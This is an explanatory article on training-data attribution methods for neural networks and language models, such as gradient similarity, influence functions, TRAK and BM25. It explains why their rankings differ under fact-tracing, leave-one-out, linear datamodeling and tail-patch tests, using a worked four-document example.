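# Why Training-Data Attribution Methods Rank Differently Under Different Evaluation Metrics

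## What do attribution methods compute, and how are they graded?

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to something the model does, such as giving a particular answer. People use the scores to trace a statement to its source, find mislabelled data and decide which data to keep. Some have proposed using the scores to decide how much to pay data owners.

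Two tests can rank the same attribution methods differently. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared BM25, a word-matching formula that doesn't use the model, with TrackStar, a method based on the model's gradients. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that raise an 8-billion-parameter language model's probability of stating it.

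### Examples, losses and gradients

A training example $z$ is one item in the training set, such as a labeled photograph, a sentence, or a web page. A model's parameters $\theta$ are its adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts the example. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), summed or averaged over the passage.

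Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the parameters. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

An attribution method gives each training example a score for a query $q$, the output whose sources we want to find. For a language model, the query is usually a prompt together with its answer, and its loss then counts only the answer's tokens. The size of the score is usually taken to express the strength of the influence, and the sign to show whether the example reinforces the behaviour or works against it (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*). The examples with the highest positive scores are the query's proponents. In the gradient formulas below, a positive score means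 that training on an example $z$ lowers the query's loss.

### Scores from gradients

The simplest gradient method follows from imagining one more training step. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, its parameters change by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, and to a first approximation the query's loss changes by $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Dropping the constant gives gradient similarity, or Grad-Dot:

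$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z,q)=\nabla\ell(q)^\top\nabla\ell(z)$$

Some examples have very large gradients and so turn up near the top of the list for almost any query. Grad-Cos, the cosine version, removes that advantage by dividing by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z,q)=\frac{\nabla\ell(q)^\top\nabla\ell(z)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(q)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z)\rVert}$$

Both formulas use only the finished model. TracIn uses several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The ideal version adds up how far the query's loss fell at every training step that used $z$. Computing that for every step costs too much, so the practical version sums gradient dot products over a few checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$, each weighted by the learning rate (the step size) at that point:

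$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\eta_c\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_c)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_c)$$

With a single checkpoint, this is the same as Grad-Dot. The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which developers of large generative models rarely use.

Influence functions come from robust statistics and start from a different thought experiment. Suppose the example had carried slightly more or less weight throughout training, and the model had then settled at the new minimum of its loss. How far would that minimum have moved? The answer involves the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. If the extra weight on $z$ is $\epsilon$, the minimum moves at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. Removing one example from a training set of $n$ corresponds to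 $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted rise in the query's loss after removal is

$$\text{IF}(z,q)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

This formula measures gradient similarity after the inverse Hessian shrinks the directions in which the loss curves steeply and stretches the flat ones. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and that the model's parameters are at that point. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, but the formula is often still useful for them.

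The larger obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters, or $10^{18}$ entries for a billion parameters. Practical second-order methods are mostly ways to avoid forming the full matrix.

EK-FAC approximates each layer's share of the curvature separately by combining two small matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other summarising the gradients that flow back to its outputs. For a layer with a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, the full curvature block has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. The approximation assumes that inputs and backward gradients are roughly independent, which isn't strictly true. The "E" refers to a further step that corrects the eigenvalues, which are the amounts of curvature along the approximation's own axes.

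TRAK compresses each gradient instead, by multiplying it with a random matrix that turns billions of entries into thousands or tens of thousands. It also starts from a different quantity, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the correct answer, where $p$ is now the model's probability for that answer. If $\phi$ is the compressed log-odds gradient of an example and $\Phi$ stacks these for the whole training set, then for one model

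$$\text{TRAK}(z,q)=\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. The last factor reduces the credit of training examples that the model already predicts with confidence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the ordinary loss contains the same factor, because it equals $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds. TRAK usually averages its terms over several independently trained models, because one training run is noisy.

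TrackStar rescales each gradient entry using the optimizer's running estimate of that entry's typical size. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction and scales the result to unit length. The score is therefore the cosine similarity between two corrected gradients.

Unrolled methods drop the assumption that the model has settled at a minimum and follow the training run as it happened. Suppose $z$ appeared once, at step $s$, in a batch of $B$ examples. Leaving it out would have shifted the parameters by $\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$, and every later step $t$ would have multiplied that shift by $I-\eta_tH_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ the Hessian on that step's batch. The estimated shift at the end of training, step $T$, is

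$$\theta_{-z}-\theta\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

and its dot product with the query's gradient gives the score. Setting every $H_t$ to zero leaves something close to TracIn.

*Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), provides two versions. MAGIC differentiates exactly through the whole training run. SOURCE cuts the run into a few segments and treats curvature and gradients as constant within each. Both need intermediate checkpoints. For a model like Llama, whose developer published only the final weights, outside researchers can therefore apply these methods only to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that they do themselves.

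### Scores from retraining

A datamodel uses no gradients. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training set, trains a fresh model on each, and records each model's output on the query. A linear formula then predicts that output from the list of examples present:

$$\hat f_q(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{z_i\in S}\beta_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution score of example $z_i$. The fit is ordinary least squares plus a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, so it needs fewer models. Here a positive score means that including the example raises the recorded output, which is often the log-odds of the correct answer.

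Data Shapley, a related method from game theory, averages the difference an example makes when it is added to subsets of every size. Computing it exactly would take a training run for each of the $2^n$ possible subsets of $n$ examples, so in practice researchers estimate it by sampling. The amount of computation such methods need motivated much of the work on gradient-based methods. The TRAK paper, for example, presents its method as a way to estimate datamodels with less computation, although Deng and colleagues point out in their survey that TRAK's formula is closer to an influence function.

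### Scores from similarity and from shared words

As text or an image passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Representation similarity compares the hidden states $h$ of query and example, by dot product or cosine:

$$\text{RepSim}(z,q)=h(q)^\top h(z)$$

In Yu and colleagues' version for language models, $h$ comes from the final layer at the last token.

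Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give a decomposition that shows how this relates to gradient similarity. By the chain rule, and leaving out signs and constants, the gradient dot product splits into three parts:

$$\nabla\ell(q)^\top\nabla\ell(z)=s(q)^\top K(q,z)\,s(z)$$

The middle term $K$ compares how the model's outputs on the two inputs depend on its parameters. The outer terms $s$ are error signals, which measure how the loss on each input would respond to a change in the model's output. Representation similarity only compares the inputs and drops both error signals. If an image classifier is held fixed and a training image is given the wrong label, the image's representation similarity score would stay the same, but its gradient score would change.

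Researchers can also compare texts with a separate embedding model, a network trained to give related texts similar vectors. Chang and colleagues used one such model, Gecko, as a baseline.

BM25, the standard form of lexical retrieval, needs only the text. It scores a document $d$ by the query words $w$ that occur in it:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{c(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{c(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

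$c(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average document length. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection, so a match on a surname counts for far more than a match on "the". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and $k_1$ controls how quickly the gain shrinks. The parameter $b$ controls the penalty for long documents. Word order does not affect the score.

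BM25 and separate embedding models thus produce the same ranking for every model trained on a given corpus, including one that learned nothing from it. For this reason, the survey says model-independent similarity methods are not, strictly speaking, data attribution, though it notes that they do well on some attribution tasks. Representation similarity, gradient similarity, EK-FAC and TrackStar all need access to the internals of one trained model. TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC also need its training history. Datamodels and Data Shapley require retraining by design, and TRAK does to a lesser degree when it averages over several models.

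Attribution methods use such different formulas that their disagreement is unsurprising. Li and colleagues note that methods often rank the same training examples in incompatible orders on the same model and dataset. Deciding which ranking is better requires a reference outside the methods themselves.

### How the tests turn scores into grades

The reference is either a set of annotations made beforehand, marking which training documents state the fact or which training images are mislabelled, or the behaviour of a model after a change to its training. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) similarly distinguishes application-specific tests, such as detecting noisy labels, from application-agnostic ones, which check predictions about models trained on parts of the data.

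Researchers usually grade document retrieval in one of two ways. Recall at $k$ measures how often the right documents appear among the $k$ highest-scored ones, but definitions vary. Chang and colleagues count the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. Yu and colleagues measure what fraction of a query's $N$ supporting documents appear in the top $N$, which is a harder standard when $N$ is large, so the two figures aren't comparable.

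Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the first correct document. If that document comes first for one query and fourth for another, the score is $(1+\tfrac14)/2=0.625$. Finding a correct document can be very hard. In Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia test, each fact had an average of 2.5 supporting sentences among 19.6 million.

The usual grade for detecting bad data is the area under the detection curve (AUC). In a typical set-up, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) flips the labels of 10% of the training set and ranks all examples by self-influence, the score of an example with itself as the query. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

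One reversal follows from the formulas alone. Any gradient has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself, so Grad-Cos gives every example the same self-influence and cannot beat guessing when examples are ranked by that score. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) point this out in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark, where Grad-Cos still did better than chance at predicting the outputs of retrained models.

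Tests that involve retraining mostly grade methods by correlation. Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same items and runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for exactly reversed order. It ignores magnitudes, so a method can score highly even if its estimates of the size of the effects are far off. Leave-one-out tests more often use Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values themselves follow a straight line.

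Retraining takes a lot of compute even at small scale. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* (2026) used only 1,024 training sequences and removed only 50 of them, one at a time, but repeating it over 50 random seeds to average out noise took 2,550 training runs. Testing on random subsets requires fewer training runs because the same retrained models serve for every training example. The *dattri* benchmark uses 50 retrained models for this purpose, compared with 5,000 for each of its leave-one-out settings.

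Neither was feasible for Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. They instead took one extra training step from the finished model on each retrieved passage, measured the change in the answer's probability, and averaged the change over the top ten passages for each query. They called this the tail-patch score.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fact tracing | How near the top of the ranking the documents stating a fact appear |
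| Bad-data detection | How well the scores separate mislabelled or corrupted examples from clean ones |
| Data selection | Performance of a model trained on the data that the scores favour |
| Leave-one-out | Correlation between scores and the changes in output when single examples are missing and the model is retrained |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Rank correlation, over random training subsets, between summed scores and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets |
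| Top-k removal | Change in behaviour after removal of the k highest-scored examples and retraining |
| Tail-patch | Change in the answer's probability after one further training step on a retrieved example |

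## Which counterfactual does each test ask about?

People often read an attribution score as a prediction of how the model would behave if a given example had been missing from its training data. Researchers check such predictions by changing the training in various ways and looking at the result, but some tests don't change the training at all.

### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Li and colleagues argue that a what-if question about training data has no definite answer until one settles three things, which together make up a counterfactual specification. The behaviour is the number to measure on the query, such as the loss or the log-odds of the correct answer. The intervention is the change to the training data, such as removing an example or giving it more weight. The training process turns that change into a new model, for instance by retraining from scratch or by taking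 one more gradient step. The influence of an example $z$ on a query $q$ is then

$$I(q,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(q;\theta'_z)-f(q;\theta)\big]$$

where $f$ is the behaviour, $\theta$ the actual model and $\theta'_z$ the model that results from the intervention on $z$. The expectation averages over randomness in training. A positive value means that the intervention raises the behaviour. If the intervention is removal, an example that supports an answer therefore gets a negative value, and most methods flip the sign.

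Influence in this sense is a quantity to estimate, or a target, and methods such as gradient similarity and influence functions each estimate some target. If two methods share a target but rank the examples differently, at least one of them is estimating it badly. Li and colleagues call this kind of disagreement approximation error. They call it specification mismatch when the methods disagree because their targets differ, which can happen even if both estimates are exactly right.

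Changing only the intervention can make a large difference. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) searched CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for the training images that individual predictions depend on. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images out of 50,000 made retrained classifiers misclassify the test image. Mislabeling the chosen images instead of removing them had the same effect with only 35 images.

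Suppose a test compares single models, each trained with one example removed. If the measured behaviour changes from the probability of the correct answer to its logarithm, or to any other quantity that always rises when the probability does, the order of the examples stays the same, because every comparison starts from the same original model. The order can change if the new quantity doesn't always rise with the probability. For example, the gap between the correct answer and its strongest competitor can shrink while the probability of the correct answer rises. The order can also change if the test averages over many models, because the average logarithm can fall while the average probability rises.

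When training has stages, a counterfactual needs to specify the training process carefully. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. An influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the model may have partly forgotten the first. It also cannot represent removing an example from the first stage only.

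A further choice arises if the model helps to produce its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) describes a learner that chooses an action, updates on the reward and then chooses again. To find the influence of the first round, one can either replay the second round exactly as it happened or let the altered learner choose its second action afresh. The two procedures give the same answer with a fixed dataset, but Rege constructs a case in which their answers have opposite signs.

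### Tests that change the training

The leave-one-out effect has the simplest specification. Write $D$ for the full training set and $f_q(S)$ for the behaviour on query $q$ of a model trained on the set $S$. If $f$ is a quantity that rises as the answer becomes likelier, then

$$\text{LOO}(z,q)=f_q(D)-f_q(D\setminus\{z\})$$

is positive for a supporting example. The intervention removes one example while everything else stays in place, and the process is full retraining.

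Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, which removes a large random part of the data instead. For $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, each containing a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the retrained models' outputs and the sums of the attribution scores $\tau$:

$$\text{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f_q(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

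The reported figure is usually an average over many queries. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable estimate. Bae and colleagues trained up to 100 models on each of 100 subsets to average out the randomness of training. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) calls this kind of test "expected leave-some-out retraining".

With $\alpha=0.5$, every model in the test is trained on a random half of the data. An example affects the LDS through the difference between models trained with it and models trained without it, averaged over the other contents of their training sets, so no step isolates the effect of that example alone. The value of $\alpha$ is therefore part of the intervention, and LDS values computed with different $\alpha$ refer to different counterfactuals.

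*RL-IF* (2026), a paper on attribution in reinforcement learning, points out that the LDS also assumes a group's influence is roughly the sum of its members' influences. Park and colleagues justify this by noting that nearly all attribution methods make the same assumption. It is built into datamodels and Shapley values, and it follows from the first-order approximation in influence functions. Quirke and colleagues need a stronger assumption for the methods in their library, namely that the effect of removing a set roughly equals the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. Scores can be roughly additive over random subsets without being leave-one-out effects, as the example below shows.

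Top-k removal deletes the k training examples that the attribution method being tested scores highest. For each of 100 test examples that a classifier got right, Bae and colleagues removed those k training examples, retrained under several random seeds, and checked whether the retrained models misclassified the test example on average. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* uses a variant called the brittleness test, which counts how many training examples must be removed before the prediction flips.

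How the data is removed can change the counterfactual here too. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) tests whether an image generator can still produce an earlier image after retraining without that image's highest-scored sources. To save computation, the test covers 20 generated images at once and removes the top 2% of the data for each, up to 40% in total. For any one image, the retrained model therefore also lacks the highest-scored sources of the other 19. The paper accounts for this by comparing the result with random removal.

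The k highest-scored examples are also not always the most influential set of k examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that they are the best set if a set's score is the sum of its members' scores. Otherwise, finding the best set requires considering combinations of examples.

The tail-patch test trains an already trained model a little more on a passage and measures the change, which Chang and colleagues describe as the passage's additive contribution. This differs from measuring the effect of removing the passage from the training data, and the difference matters in their Wikipedia test. The model had trained on C4, a corpus of web text, but the candidate sentences came from a separate dataset. One can train the model on any of these sentences, but can remove a sentence from the training data only if C4 contains it.

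Tail-patch tests nearly the same counterfactual that Grad-Dot approximates, except that Chang and colleagues use the pretraining optimizer, take a finite step and measure probability instead of loss. Influence functions approximate a different counterfactual, because they assume that the model settles at a new minimum after the training data changes.

Other papers use the name tail-patch for a somewhat different intervention. *LoRIF* takes one step on all k retrieved examples together, whereas Chang and colleagues take a separate step on each. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also takes a joint step, using 128 examples to match the pretraining batch size, and measures log-probability. A joint step favours examples whose gradients reinforce one another, while separate steps favour examples that are individually strong.

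Data selection reverses the removal tests by training only on the highest-scored examples. It usually measures performance on a whole test set, so an example can be valuable here without much affecting the model's behaviour on any particular query.

### Tests that grade against labels

Fact tracing evaluates attribution methods without changing the training. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) count the training sentences that express a fact as its true proponents. This label depends only on the text, so it would be the same even if the model had learned nothing from the sentence.

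Akyürek and colleagues tried to make these labels better reflect which sentences caused the model to learn a fact. They found facts that a pretrained model did not know and fine-tuned it on sentences stating them until it had memorised them. The model must then have learned each fact during fine-tuning, though not necessarily from the labelled sentences. For example, it could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, but the dataset mostly labels only literal statements of a fact. To rule out such inferences, they built a second dataset with invented facts.

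Even then, the labels identify a group of sentences without showing how much each one contributed. Queries about real facts in this benchmark had 83 proponents on average, counting versions of the same sentence with different words masked out. All of a query's proponents have the same label, although the model may have needed only a few of them.

When nobody has annotated the text, a second model can label it. Chang and colleagues did this for C4, using a language model trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement. They checked 100 positive and 100 negative labels by hand and found that 13% and 11%, respectively, were wrong. A better labeling model would make fewer errors, but its labels still wouldn't measure influence. Open-ended text may have no single correct source to label. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) rejects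 retrieval tests for this reason, since a generated story may draw on style and facts from many documents.

Bad-data detection does not measure the effect of an intervention, even though the researcher deliberately flips labels. The flipped labels only provide a known answer to grade against. The attribution method is applied to a model trained on the corrupted data, and its grade does not depend on how a model trained without the corruption would behave. Some studies, including one by Li and colleagues, then remove the flagged examples and retrain, which is a top-k removal test with accuracy on clean data as the measured behaviour.

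| Test | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output on the query | Remove one example | Retraining |
| LDS | Output on the query | Remove a random share, $1-\alpha$, of the data | Retraining |
| Top-k removal | Output on the query, or whether it is still correct | Remove the k highest-scored examples | Retraining |
| Tail-patch | Probability of the answer | Add a retrieved example, or a batch of them | One step from the finished model |
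| Data selection | Usually performance on a test set | Keep only a chosen set | Training or fine-tuning on that set |
| Fact tracing | None: the label records whether a text states the fact | None | None |
| Bad-data detection | None: the label records whether the researcher corrupted the example | None | None |

Bae and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how tasks such as fact retrieval or mislabel detection relate to counterfactual prediction, so progress on one may not carry over to the other. A method can do well on both kinds of test only if the documents that state a fact, or the examples with wrong labels, are also the ones whose removal or addition changes the model's output.

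### Four documents, one fact

A small example shows how far apart these questions can be. Suppose that three documents in a training set state that Carleton College is in the USA. A fourth lists American colleges without mentioning Carleton, and so only makes "USA" a likelier answer. The query asks which country Carleton College is in. Let the behaviour be a score that is 1 if the model trained on at least one of the three statements, plus 0.1 if it trained on the fourth document. If $x_i$ is 1 when document $i$ is in the training set and 0 when it is not, then

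$$f=1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)+0.1\,x_4$$

There is no randomness in training here and nothing to approximate, so every effect can be worked out exactly.

With all four documents present, the score is 1.1. Removing any one of the three documents that state the fact leaves the score at 1.1, because the model still learns the fact from the other two. Removing the fourth document lowers it to 1.0. The exact leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The fact labels, which record whether each document states the fact, are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

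Zeros of this kind are a known feature of leave-one-out. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, explain that removing an example takes away only the information that no other example carries, so the information it shares with others remains. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives a small dataset in which three examples have non-zero leave-one-out values. Duplicating every example makes all the values zero.

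The labels and the leave-one-out effects can each serve as the scores of an attribution method. In a fact-tracing test, the labels are perfect by definition. The leave-one-out scores rank the fourth document first, so the first correct document comes second and the reciprocal rank is 0.5. The leave-one-out scores are perfect by definition in a leave-one-out test, where the labels have a Pearson correlation of −1 with the true effects.

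The winner under top-k removal depends on k. With k = 1, ranking by the labels removes one statement and leaves the score unchanged, while ranking by leave-one-out scores removes the fourth document and lowers the score by 0.1. The score changes are the same with k = 2. With k = 3, ranking by the labels removes all three statements and lowers the score by 1, while ranking by leave-one-out scores removes the fourth document and two statements and still lowers the score by only 0.1. Leave-one-out effects do not add up here: the three statements' individual effects sum to 0, but removing all three together lowers the score by 1.

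Data selection tests which documents to include in training, rather than which to remove. If only one document can be included, selecting by label gives a statement and the trained model scores 1, while selecting by leave-one-out score gives the fourth document and the model scores 0.1. If two can be included, selecting by label gives two statements and the model still scores 1, while selecting by leave-one-out score gives the fourth document and one statement, and the model scores 1.1. This example can't give a tail-patch result, because the formula depends only on whether a document is present, not on the effect of another training pass over it.

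For the test on random subsets, suppose each document stays in the training set independently with probability $a$. In a large training set, this is almost the same as drawing a fixed share $\alpha=a$ of the data, as in the LDS. A statement makes a difference only if both of the others are missing, which happens with probability $(1-a)^2$. The fourth document always adds 0.1. A statement's average effect is larger than that when half the data is missing (0.25 at $a=0.5$) and smaller when a tenth is missing (0.01 at $a=0.9$).

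*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that these averages are also the coefficients of the best-fitting linear datamodel when examples enter the training set independently and the fit has no penalty. A datamodel would therefore be correct to rank the statements first when fitted at $a=0.5$ and the fourth document first when fitted at $a=0.9$.

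To grade the two original sets of scores, add up the scores of the documents in each subset, as the LDS does. The labels predict $g=x_1+x_2+x_3$, the number of statements present. The leave-one-out scores predict $h=0.1\,x_4$. The Pearson correlation between a prediction and the actual behaviour is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each $x_i$ has variance $a(1-a)$, and its covariance with $f$ is that variance times the document's average effect. Hence

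$$\text{Cov}(g,f)=3a(1-a)(1-a)^2,\qquad \text{Var}(g)=3a(1-a)$$

$$\text{Cov}(h,f)=0.01\,a(1-a),\qquad \text{Var}(h)=0.01\,a(1-a)$$

The behaviour varies for two separate reasons. All three statements are missing with probability $(1-a)^3$, and the fourth document comes and goes on its own:

$$\text{Var}(f)=(1-a)^3\big[1-(1-a)^3\big]+0.01\,a(1-a)$$

Dividing gives the two correlations:

$$r_{\text{labels}}=(1-a)^2\sqrt{\frac{3a(1-a)}{\text{Var}(f)}},\qquad r_{\text{LOO}}=0.1\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\text{Var}(f)}}$$

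At $a=0.5$, the variance of $f$ is $0.125\times0.875+0.0025=0.1119$. The labels score $0.25\times\sqrt{0.75/0.1119}\approx0.65$, and the leave-one-out effects score $0.1\times\sqrt{0.25/0.1119}\approx0.15$. At $a=0.9$, the variance is $0.001\times0.999+0.0009=0.0019$. The labels score $0.01\times\sqrt{0.27/0.0019}\approx0.12$, and the leave-one-out effects score $0.1\times\sqrt{0.09/0.0019}\approx0.69$.

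| | $a=0.5$ | $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of one statement | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average effect of the fourth document | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that all three statements are missing | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Pearson correlation, fact labels | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Pearson correlation, exact leave-one-out effects | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The labels correctly record what the documents say, and the leave-one-out effects correctly record what happens when one document is removed. Which set of scores does better depends on whether the test removes half of the data or a tenth. The two do equally well at $a\approx0.76$, close to the largest of the shares on which Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels (10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the data).

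In this example, the best possible additive scores are the average effects themselves, and they reach a correlation of only 0.66 at $a=0.5$ and 0.70 at $a=0.9$. The rest of the variation arises because the three statements can substitute for one another, which a sum cannot represent. A low score on such a test can therefore result from non-additive effects as well as from a poor attribution method.

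The result also depends on the choice of correlation. The calculation above uses Pearson because it is easy to do by hand, but Park and colleagues define the LDS with Spearman. Under Spearman, the leave-one-out effects already score higher at $a=0.5$, with about 0.74 against 0.38 for the labels. This is because seven out of eight subsets contain at least one statement, and within that group the ranking of outputs depends only on the fourth document, however small its effect. At $a=0.2$ the labels score higher under Spearman too, with about 0.89 against 0.37, so the same reversal occurs at a lower value of $a$. *RL-IF* reports both correlations for its tests.

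Averaging over all values of $a$ avoids having to choose one. The result is the Shapley value, which is one third for each statement and 0.1 for the fourth document. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) instead proposes the Banzhaf value for valuing training data. It gives equal weight to every possible subset, which amounts to setting $a=0.5$, so each statement gets 0.25. Both methods rank the statements first here, but their values differ more as the number of copies grows. With ten documents stating the fact, their Shapley values still add up to 1, while their Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02.

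Whether zero leave-one-out values for duplicated data are a fault depends on the purpose. The paper on nearest-neighbour classification treats them as uninformative, but *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) treats them as an advantage in data markets. If a market pays sellers by Shapley value, a seller can earn more by submitting copies of the same data. Under leave-one-out or Banzhaf values, the total payment for the copies shrinks towards zero as their number grows.

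The example is exaggerated in one respect, because a single statement has the whole effect and further ones add nothing. Saunshi and colleagues study a smoother case, in which the probability of the right answer is an S-shaped function of how many related examples the model saw. The probability levels off near 1, so removing one example may barely change it, while removing many makes the right answer unlikely. The log-odds do not level off, and in this case the effects of single examples on them add up exactly. A test that measures probability or accuracy is therefore more prone to this kind of reversal than one that measures log-odds. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to a quantity similar to the log-odds, the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Redundancy can still matter with this quantity. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, they found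 that a datamodel fitted on 10% subsets gave its largest weights to a group of near-duplicates, which the datamodel fitted on 50% subsets did not pick out.

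## Why does word matching beat gradients at finding documents that state a fact?

Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing in 2022, and BM25 did better on its real facts than every method that used the model. The real facts are in FTRACE-TREX, which consists of sentences from encyclopedia abstracts annotated with each fact's subject and object. Each of its 1.56 million training examples is a sentence with the subject or object blanked out. The queries are short template sentences about the same facts, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with "piano" as the answer.

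Computing gradients for every example would have taken too much compute, so the researchers scored a smaller candidate set for each query. It contained all the labelled supporting sentences, BM25's 100 highest-scored examples, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 examples drawn at random. BM25's grade on this set is exact because the set includes its top results. The other methods' grades are upper bounds because the set contains fewer wrong examples than the full data.

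The test used mT5-base, a language model with 580 million parameters. It covered facts for which the model ranked the right answer outside its top three guesses before fine-tuning and first afterwards. BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78 without any tuning. Representation similarity reached 0.64 and TracIn 0.49, even with a tuned choice of layers, checkpoints and normalisation. TracIn rose to 0.62 with gradients from early pretraining checkpoints, and combining it with representation similarity gave 0.68.

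The paper attributes word matching's advantage to saturation. If the model's loss on a fact is already close to zero at the start of the period TracIn covers, the gradient is also close to zero, and the score is little help in tracing the fact's source. The model's pretraining text included all of Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the facts it got wrong. The credit for a fact may also be spread over many similar sentences, leaving little for each one. TracIn's better result with early checkpoints fits the saturation explanation, since the loss was still high then.

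That result also suggests that TracIn was partly measuring how similar two texts are, because the model had not yet trained on the benchmark's examples at those checkpoints. Both TracIn and representation similarity worked best when restricted to the embedding layer, which turns individual tokens into vectors. The researchers took this as a sign that much of representation similarity's success came from shared words.

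To test saturation, they used their second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, which has 5,000 invented entities and 50,000 invented facts. Here TracIn had a mean reciprocal rank of 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Of the ten highest-scored results, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25. But unlike in the first dataset, the facts were new to the model, and each entity had four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that word matching would often miss. Either change could have caused the reversal.

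BM25 still beats gradient methods on real sentences when the models are larger. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) reran a smaller version of FTRACE-TREX on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. BM25 found 78% to 87% of the labelled sentences within its top 50, while the best gradient method for each model found 17% to 26%. Gradient methods did better than BM25 on the paper's own dataset, which has deliberately corrupted entities. Benchmarks like these differ in text, queries and task, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

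### Invented facts with controlled variations

Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (October 2026) to vary these properties separately. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it.

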